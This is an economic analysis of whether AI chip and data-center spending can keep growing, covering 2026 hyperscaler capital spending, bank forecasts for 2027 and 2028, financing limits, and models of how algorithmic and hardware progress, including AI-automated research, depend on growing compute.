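Spending on AI chips and data centers will probably grow fast again in 2027, but it can't grow 70% a year for long. AI investment is now close to 1% of world output. If it grew 70% a year while the economy grew 3%, it would reach 5% of output in about three years and 20% in about six, which is about the share a typical Western country invests in everything, including housing and roads. Several forecasters expect AI spending to slow much sooner, in 2028.

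### A forecast from 2022

People have predicted the end of such a boom before. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that growth in training compute would soon run into limits on money and chips. The compute behind the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. At Google's advertised cloud prices, a training run on that trend would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than US annual GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed US annual GDP by May 2027.

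The supply of chips looked just as tight. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. If the growth in training compute stayed on trend, by December 2025 training one model would take every AI chip in the world's data centers for three years. Even if their count was ten times too low, that point would come only a year later. They expected the trend to break within two to three years and thought it might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

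The trend did break. Epoch AI measured fivefold yearly growth in training compute, which compounds to about 10,000-fold since 2020, whereas the old trend would have given roughly a millionfold. But Lohn and Musser also expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and narrower applications than on more compute, and companies instead kept buying compute on a far larger scale. They doubted that anyone would soon spend even $13 billion on a single model. Like Cotra, they used the Apollo program as a benchmark, but they put it at 2.2% of US GDP a year, more than twice the rate her figures imply. Worldwide AI investment now equals about 3% of US GDP.

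When growth is this fast, the exact ceiling has little effect on when growth must slow. That was true of training compute in 2022 and is true of spending now. At 70% growth a year, raising the ceiling from 5% of world output to 20% delays the slowdown by less than three years. The growth rate matters much more. If spending grew 30% a year instead, it would take about 13 years to go from 1% of output to 20%. Lohn and Musser were right that the old pace couldn't last, but their method couldn't predict how fast growth would be afterward.

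### Spending in 2026 and forecasts to 2028

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of this spending is for AI, though Amazon's also covers warehouses and delivery. The quarter's total was 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion. Spending grew about 70% in 2025, to roughly $425 billion, and the companies' plans for 2026 imply another rise of about 70%.

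| Company | Spending in third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 as of January | Plan for 2026 as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

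Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them.

Other forecasters also expect growth in 2027 but disagree about how much. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* reports forecasts from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Entext, a London research firm. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports those from the market researcher TrendForce; LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports those from Bank of America; and Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports those from the credit-rating agency Moody's. The forecasts cover different companies and kinds of spending, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals.

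| Forecaster | What it counts | Spending in 2027 | Growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capital spending | $1.4 trillion | nearly 100% |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI spending of the largest cloud companies | $1.2 trillion | 50% |
| Bank of America | Largest cloud companies | up to $1.16 trillion | – |
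| Moody's | Five largest US cloud companies and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | over $1 trillion | about 25% or more |
| Entext | Largest cloud companies | – | about 25% |

JPMorgan, the most optimistic about 2027, expects spending to level off in 2028. It expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on data centers between 2027 and 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. That equals its forecast for 2027 alone, so JPMorgan appears to expect the plateau to last several years. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reports two other forecasts for 2028. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capital spending to grow 12%, and an economist at Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall about 10%. Alibaba has already indicated that it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers.

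The forecasts for 2028 are less reliable than those for 2027. Even one-year forecasts have recently been too low: during 2026 the four companies raised their plans by around $90 billion, and TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. Signed contracts make a collapse in spending in 2027 unlikely. At the end of September Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and Meta has commitments of about $825 billion, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). These obligations are spread over many years, so they don't guarantee growth after 2027.

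### Taking compute from other users

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for a while by using a larger share of the world's existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Total operational compute is uncertain because it depends on how long chips take to install. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

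In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the total triples. Their share after t years is then

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

Their share of the chips doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Once they have most of the chips, their computing power can't grow much faster than the total. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the total would have to quadruple each year too. With chips improving 30% to 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7- to 3.1-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, Epoch AI's rough figure for 2027, spending would reach $19 to $29 trillion after three years, or around a fifth of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

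The illustration's assumption that total compute triples each year is optimistic. If chips improve 49% a year, spending would have to double every year to achieve that. If spending grows 70% a year instead, total compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the two companies would reach 80% of the total in three years rather than five. However, OpenAI may not keep quadrupling its compute. It expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12, and its compute per watt keeps growing 34% a year, its compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. If both companies grew at that rate, they would again take about five years to reach 80%.

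Other users won't give up their chips cheaply, and many of those chips are under long-term contracts. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on compute in 2025.

Like OpenAI's earlier gains in share, such deals mostly move AI labor between companies. The world's supply does grow when an owner switches a chip from recommending posts and ads to running AI workers. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI chips did this recommendation work in mid-2025, but an owner can reassign each chip only once.

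### Whether revenue and investors can pay for it

Epoch AI reported that by May 2026, AI investment consumed most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $496.7 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish summary of their accounts. Their investment had grown 93% in a year, while their cash from operations had grown only 24%. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, which had cost them over $66 billion in the same period of 2025, but they can make that saving only once.

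Meta (2026) reported a third-quarter operating profit of $13 billion, so its capital spending was 2.7 times its operating profit. Profit fell 37% from a year earlier, though Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes part of the drop to legal settlements.

If the four companies' investment grew 70% a year from their 2026 plans and their cash from operations kept growing 24% a year, they would need about $420 billion from other sources in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028. JPMorgan expects AI-related borrowers of all kinds to raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and considers debt markets close to their limit at that level. On these figures, the four companies look able to afford 70% growth in 2027 but not again in 2028, unless cash from operations grows much faster or shareholders contribute more.

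Technology companies have started selling shares to help fund their AI spending. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from share sales and $28.7 billion from new debt in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. In October Meta launched a share offering of about $35 billion and said it planned to sell up to $60 billion more. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, but they sell chips to companies like Meta, so their interest is weak evidence that independent investors approve of the spending.

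Lenders are becoming warier. UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely* quotes a bond manager who says that debt from Oracle and SpaceX trades as if its credit rating were much lower than it is. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its third-quarter results, but investors may have been reacting to the slowdown in its search business and its $8.7 billion loss on investments in other companies as well as to its spending.

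The best argument for continued growth is that customers are paying for AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled to about $6 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $24 billion, so revenue was growing faster than compute costs. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

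Some of that demand depends on the same investors, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay their cloud bills partly with money they have raised. Revenue can also grow quickly but still more slowly than spending. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, but that business's capital spending has just doubled in a year.

The research firm Gartner expects revenue to fall short. It warned that companies might have to write down over $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030 if they keep investing at the current pace, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*. But Gartner's revenue forecasts may be too low. It expects customers to spend $51 billion on generative AI models in 2027, only slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. Gartner counts some AI products separately, including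 $67 billion for agents and assistants, so the comparison is rough.

AI could also raise the ceiling on spending by making the world economy grow faster, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. This probably won't help soon. Moody's does not expect AI to raise productivity much across the economy in 2027, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Even if AI did speed up the economy, growth in spending would slow. Once AI investment stopped rising as a share of output, it could grow only as fast as the economy, and even explosive economic growth of 30% a year is less than half the rate at which AI investment is growing now.

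### What could stop spending from growing

In a financial stall, investors stop covering the gap between what AI companies spend and what they earn. Moody's warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at companies with weaker finances. Compute per dollar would probably rise at first, because Nvidia would find it harder to keep its large profit margin and chip rents would fall. Gartner expects over 80% of neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to stop operating independently by 2030. Most of their chips would presumably keep running under new owners. Later, chipmakers with lower sales would have less money to develop better chips.

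Tight budgets would also give developers a stronger reason to reduce the compute needed per task. Meta says its Muse model takes a great deal of compute to run. It expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this will make Muse profitable once its products reach scale. But a company short of money may cut the experiments that lead to such savings.

A shortage of chips, power or buildings is harder to see in the spending figures, because buyers bid up prices and spending can keep rising even when the amount of new compute doesn't. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that part of the growth TrendForce forecasts comes from higher component costs, and Gartner partly attributes the 81% rise it expects in server spending to memory prices. In the labor identity, such a shortage lowers h, the compute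 each dollar buys, even if S keeps growing.

There are already signs of such a stall. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Buyers have reserved almost all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. A grid connection takes years in northern Virginia, a center of the industry, and up to ten years in parts of Europe. If power is the main limit, buyers will favor chips that do more work per watt, even if they cost more. Developers would also gain more from reducing the compute each task needs, since they couldn't simply buy more chips. Supply shortages should ease as new factories and power plants open, but investors who have lost money may stay away for years.

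Companies or governments could also deliberately restrain growth. Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar forecast for 2027 assumes no serious "pacing" of this kind in the AI market. US voters showed support for stricter regulation of data centers in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Key4biz. The effect on AI labor would depend on what was restrained. Limits on data center construction would make chips cheaper, because fewer buyers would have somewhere to put them, but would make space in existing data centers more expensive.

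A limit on training new models would free chips to run existing ones, so the supply of AI labor could rise at first. Later, supply would grow more slowly if further efficiency gains depended on training new models. Restrictions on who may buy chips mainly change where the chips go. US export rules bar sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but still let those companies use them remotely. As long as chips are scarce, other buyers will take the ones Chinese companies can't buy, so the rules don't necessarily reduce the world's total spending.

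## Whether efficiency gains depend on growing compute

Chips and algorithms get better partly because companies pay people to improve them, and much of the work on algorithms involves experiments that use large amounts of compute. If spending stopped growing, both would probably improve more slowly. Algorithms would be affected more than chips, because the research effort behind them has been growing much faster.

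### Research budgets in the Davidson and GATE models

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson modeled AI development with the same three factors as Cotra. She extended the past trend in FLOP per dollar, whereas he made both FLOP per dollar and software efficiency depend on research:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative research spending)^r

Each time cumulative research spending (the total spent on research so far) doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Davidson's fit to historical data gave an r of about 5 for chips and 1.25 for software, though he calls his estimate of software research spending shaky.

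A constant research budget still adds to cumulative spending every year, but by a smaller percentage each time, so progress slows gradually. The gains below are calculated from Davidson's estimated returns to research and assume that cumulative spending has been growing 5% a year for chips, his estimate of recent growth, and 25% a year for software, his forecast for once investors recognize AI's potential.

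| | Ten-year gain if the budget keeps growing | If it stays level | If it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12-fold | 7.6-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Software | 23-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.8-fold |

Freezing the budget reduces chip progress by about a fifth in log terms and software progress by half. Cumulative spending on chip research responds slowly to changes in the yearly budget, so extra money also takes time to help. If growth in yearly spending rose from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10%.

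*GATE* has a similar equation for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A:

growth of A = θ × A^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

In this equation, I is the year's spending on software research, θ sets how productive that spending is, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to it. A positive φ means that improvements get harder to find as A rises. Λ falls from 1 to 0 as A approaches a ceiling. When A is halfway to the ceiling in log terms, progress is half as fast as it would be without the ceiling. With no ceiling and λ = 1, the equation is Davidson's model with r = 1/φ. Chips follow an equation of the same form.

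In *GATE*, the effect of a spending cut depends on which budget shrinks. If companies buy fewer chips, the installed stock grows more slowly, and it shrinks if purchases don't replace the 30% lost each year. Each remaining purchase costs less, because slower expansion puts less strain on the supply chain. A cut in chip research affects only chips bought later, while a cut in software research slows improvement across all chips, including those already installed.

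A company in *GATE* could stop buying chips without slowing its software research, because the model treats money as the only input to that research. Epoch AI chose this for simplicity and acknowledges that the model can't show how algorithmic gains vary with the amount of compute. Davidson's model treats compute for experiments as a separate input, so a shortage of chips can slow software progress however many researchers are working on it.

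### Algorithms that work better at scale

The strongest evidence that algorithmic progress has relied on growing compute comes from training small models with old and new methods. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

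Researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most of these changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. With all of its improvements, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it displaced. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so estimates that multiply published improvements are likely to be too high.

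They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to 2023 training budgets gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and improvements that work equally well at every size add a 2.6-fold gain.

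Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold, roughly half the total in an earlier version of the paper. The two that depend on scale make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain in log terms. On these trends, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.2, even without new algorithms.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline algorithm. A series of ever-larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but there is no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because the series has a constant twofold advantage over them.

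On fixed compute, algorithms would probably improve faster than 9% a year, the rate that corresponds to the 2.6-fold gain, because an algorithm that works best at large scale usually still helps at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain for very small training runs was roughly 20- to 76-fold over eleven years, or 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year. The 76-fold figure includes published estimates for better data and text processing.

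The result also applies less to compute per unit of work than to training. Compute per task fell an estimated threefold per year in 2024 and 2025, but that estimate compares Transformers with other Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the fall. Reinforcement learning and other recent methods may also work better at scale, but the experiments cover innovations only through 2023.

The study's main weakness is its long extrapolation, since its trends start at training runs about a million times smaller than those of 2023. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. Even so, the two scale-dependent gains account for most of the total when the difference between the two trends is 25% larger or smaller.

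Limited compute could also prevent researchers from finding good algorithms. An idea that would save a lot of compute in a large training run may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test. But the study detected the Transformer's growing advantage with tiny models, by comparing how performance improved with compute instead of looking at one model size. Researchers with few chips could do the same, at least for ideas whose effects follow a steady trend.

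### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A company with a fixed number of chips could hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, and have them choose and design experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far labor can replace compute in this way. They define research effort as

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

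K is research compute, L is research labor and γ is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, more labor can raise research effort without limit. If it is below 1, the available compute caps research effort. The next table gives examples with equal weights on labor and compute.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labor and the same compute | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
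|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold | None |
| 0.89 | 7-fold | About 325-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how companies reacted as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If a 1% rise in the relative cost of staff leads a company to use more than 1% more compute per employee, σ is above 1. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which means labor easily replaces compute.

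Another version of the analysis assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest AI models, so each useful experiment takes more compute as those models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model used for the analysis, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

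The basic estimate of σ is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onward lowers it to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. A σ this close to 1 would still leave a lot of room for labor to help, as the table shows.

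The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. If the true fraction was different but constant, this would matter little, but changes over time could bias both estimates. The assumption is especially problematic for the version with large experiments, because that regression uses training compute to help explain research compute per employee, and research compute was itself calculated from training compute. The regression's close fit is therefore largely a result of the assumption.

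Even if large experiments are necessary, researchers might not have to run fewer of them if spending stopped growing. If training runs stopped growing too, so would the experiments needed to improve them, and a flat budget would buy more compute as chips got cheaper. But companies that kept enlarging their training runs on a flat budget would have to give up experiments.

### AI researchers on fixed compute

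Eth and Davidson argue the opposing case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI systems can do all AI research, they argue, software might improve faster and faster even if the amount of hardware never changed. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would improve the software further.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the return to research in Davidson's model, but with research effort as the input instead of spending. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if r is above 1, while they get longer and progress dwindles if r is below 1.

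Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. A single researcher takes two months to write the two papers needed to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up.

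The best-documented estimate of r comes from computer vision and has a median of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because historical progress took place while compute was growing. The result depends on these adjustments. Halving the computer vision median to account for fixed hardware, without first raising it for the other gains, gives an r of 0.7.

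Even if r were 0.7, software could improve quickly for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month, software would become about 30 times better in just under a year. How fast software improves at the start of full automation therefore matters as much as whether progress eventually peters out.

They offer several reasons why a shortage of experiments might not stop the loop. With better algorithms, an experiment of a given size needs less compute, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could find mistakes before an experiment began, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on prompting and other methods that need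 little training.

The point about experiments needing less compute is weaker if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best training runs. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase what a company can do with its training compute and its research compute by the same factor, so a company that uses the savings to train larger models can't run more experiments at that scale than before. Predicting large-scale results from small tests looks more promising, since Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's advantage this way. But the successful predictions of GPT-4's performance show only that researchers can forecast how well a chosen method will work, which is easier than finding a better one.

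Training time could also slow the loop, because each new generation of AI takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of every efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold improvement, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. They expect training time to delay accelerating progress but not prevent it. That is plausible if gains arrive quickly, but developers give up some capability each time they shorten a training run.

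The whole argument assumes that AI can do every research task. As long as people still have to do some of them, they limit the rest. Tadepalli shows that even with unlimited effective compute, research capacity cannot exceed

human researchers / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ, here between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Davidson's best guess for these bottlenecks corresponds to a σ of two thirds, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of research could then raise its output at most eightfold, while automating 90% could raise it a thousandfold.

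### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more human researchers or compute. Their condition is that the product of three effects exceeds 1:

(effect of research on algorithms) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

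Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises 1%. The effect of research on algorithms is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On that scale, the effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

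They use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents launched, which is about 60% of the required strength. They call the calculation very rough but note that the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold a year but also cite an estimate of tenfold for all stages of AI development. If the tenfold figure is used and the other assumptions stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of the current effect. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently grown much more than threefold a year, the return on it is lower and the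 threshold is higher.

Another method they describe gives less reason to expect acceleration soon. The effect of better AI on research should equal γ × s, where s is the share of the research budget spent on running AI and γ measures how much a more capable AI is worth compared with running more copies of it. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI if γ is 0.3, and the entire budget if it is 0.15.

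Feedback from better AI can reduce a slowdown in efficiency gains even when it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when research staff and compute suddenly stop growing. With a return to research of 1 and no help from better AI, efficiency would rise 6.5-fold over the next five years instead of 243-fold. Feedback at 60% of the strength needed to sustain itself would raise the gain to about 18-fold, or 1.8-fold a year on average. This illustration follows from their model but is not their projection. It somewhat understates the gains if only spending stalled, because cheaper chips would still add compute. However, it concerns training efficiency, and the compute needed to run a model may fall more slowly.

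AI will probably speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making inference more efficient, than in designing new types of models. More efficient inference would directly increase the supply of AI labor by lowering the compute needed per unit of work. But such gains can reach a limit. Chip utilization, for example, can't exceed 100%. And if two steps of a task use equal amounts of compute, eliminating the compute used by one cuts the total only by half.

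### How cheaper AI affects spending

Growth in compute also depends on efficiency gains, because more efficient algorithms make AI cheaper and so change how much people spend on it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model trained on relatively little compute, and many commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued that spending was more likely to rise, as long as AI can readily replace other inputs such as human labor.

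The elasticity of substitution decides this as well, now between AI and everything else a company buys. If the elasticity is constant, then

AI spending / other spending = constant × (price of AI / price of other inputs)^(1 − σ)

When the price of AI falls, AI's share of the budget rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. Suppose a company spends $10 of every $100 on AI. Better algorithms then reduce the compute that AI work needs, which cuts its price to a third of what it was. The company's total budget and the price of chips stay the same.

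| σ | New spending on AI | AI work bought | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | 7.5 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 | $10 | 3 times as much | The same |
| 0.5 | $6 | 1.8 times as much | 40% less |

The company gets more AI work in every case, but it has a reason to buy more chips only if its elasticity is high. A company with a low elasticity has limited use for AI and spends most of what it saves on other things.

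Computing has shown both patterns. As it got cheaper, spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined relative to the economy. Epoch AI suggests that computers at first replaced other inputs easily, until the market became saturated. A person who already owns a good phone gains little from a second one. This is plausible, but the share of spending also depends on new products and investor enthusiasm, so it can't identify the elasticity by itself.

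Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era while algorithms became more efficient. Efficiency gains therefore don't necessarily reduce spending, though the trend doesn't show how much of the increase they caused. Epoch AI suggests two ways they could have contributed. Better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a more capable model. They also let customers afford more AI work, which raises total spending if AI substitutes well for other inputs. Methods that only make small models cheaper give developers less reason to enlarge their training runs.

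Epoch AI argues that if AI could replace people in every job, spending on compute could approach the share of output now paid to workers, about 60% in the United States. At the time, all computing hardware accounted for about 0.6% of output, which would leave room for a 100-fold increase. But this argument assumes AI can do all human work, and demand for today's models may be much less elastic. Finance and chip supply also limit spending, however high demand is. If the price of AI work falls threefold, a company that can't increase its AI budget gets only three times as much work, even if it would have paid for more.

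## What happens to AI labor if spending stops growing

AI labor would keep growing if yearly spending leveled off, and the slowdown in the first year would be modest. In a simple calculation, growth falls from 7.5-fold a year to 5.7-fold if chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates. The gap widens every year, and those improvements may depend on growing budgets.

### Level spending still adds chips

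The calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that purchases of AI compute have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For every 100 units bought in the past year, 40 were bought the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on. If every chip still runs, the installed stock is 167 units, or 1.67 times the past year's purchases.

If inflation-adjusted spending stays at last year's level while chips improve 49% a year, the same budget buys 149 units in the first year. This raises the stock from 167 to 316, or 1.9-fold. The budget buys 222 units in the second year and 331 in the third, so the stock grows 1.7-fold and then 1.6-fold. Growth approaches 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve.

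The delay happens because the boom left a stock that is small relative to yearly purchases. Even if chips stopped improving, repeating last year's purchases would add 100 units to a stock of 167, an increase of 60%. The next 100 units would add less than 40%, because the stock would have grown to 267.

| Growth of the installed stock | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
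| Chips improve 49% a year, all keep running | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 98-fold |
| Chips improve 49% a year, owners retire them after five years | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 86-fold |
| Chips stop improving, all keep running | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 7-fold |
| Chips stop improving, owners retire them after five years | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold | none | 3-fold |

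Retiring old chips hardly matters at first because chips more than five years old supply only about 1% of the compute when spending stops growing. It matters much more if chips also stop improving, because each year's purchases then make up a fifth of the fleet, and from the fifth year on they only replace what owners retire. Owners short of electricity might retire old chips sooner, since newer ones do more work with the same power.

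The first-year figure depends on how fast purchases grew before the stall. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so the stock at the end of the year would be 1.5 times that year's purchases. Level spending would then double the stock in the first year. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth in purchases has slowed since 2024, though it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If purchases had only been doubling each year, the stock would be twice the last year's purchases and would grow 1.75-fold in the first year of a stall.

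Growth also depends on when spending levels off, because chips improve in spurts. If spending had leveled off between 2023 and mid-2024, when performance per dollar rose only 6% a year, AI labor would have grown about 1.6-fold in the first year under the same assumptions. If it leveled off in a year when a new generation of chips doubled performance per dollar, AI labor would grow 2.2-fold.

The stock would grow even if spending fell. If spending fell 10%, as one economist expects AI investment to do in 2028, the stock would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year. With chips improving 49% and owners retiring them after five years, spending would have to fall about 98% before retirements exceeded new purchases in the first year.

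### Adding efficiency gains

The next table multiplies growth in the stock by three possible rates of improvement in the compute needed per task. In the first case, that compute keeps falling threefold a year. In the second, it falls 1.5-fold a year, close to the pace that the model from Cunningham and colleagues gives over five years if research inputs stop growing and better AI doesn't help with research. In the third, it stops falling. All three cases assume that every chip keeps running and that the share of chips used for inference stays the same.

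| Chips | Compute per unit of work | AI labor growth in year 1 | In year 3 | In year 10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve 49% a year | Falls 3-fold a year | 5.7-fold | 4.8-fold | 4.5-fold | 5.8 million-fold |
| Improve 49% a year | Falls 1.5-fold a year | 2.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 5,600-fold |
| Improve 49% a year | Stops falling | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 98-fold |
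| Stop improving | Falls 3-fold a year | 4.8-fold | 3.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 410,000-fold |
| Stop improving | Falls 1.5-fold a year | 2.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold | 400-fold |
| Stop improving | Stops falling | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 7-fold |

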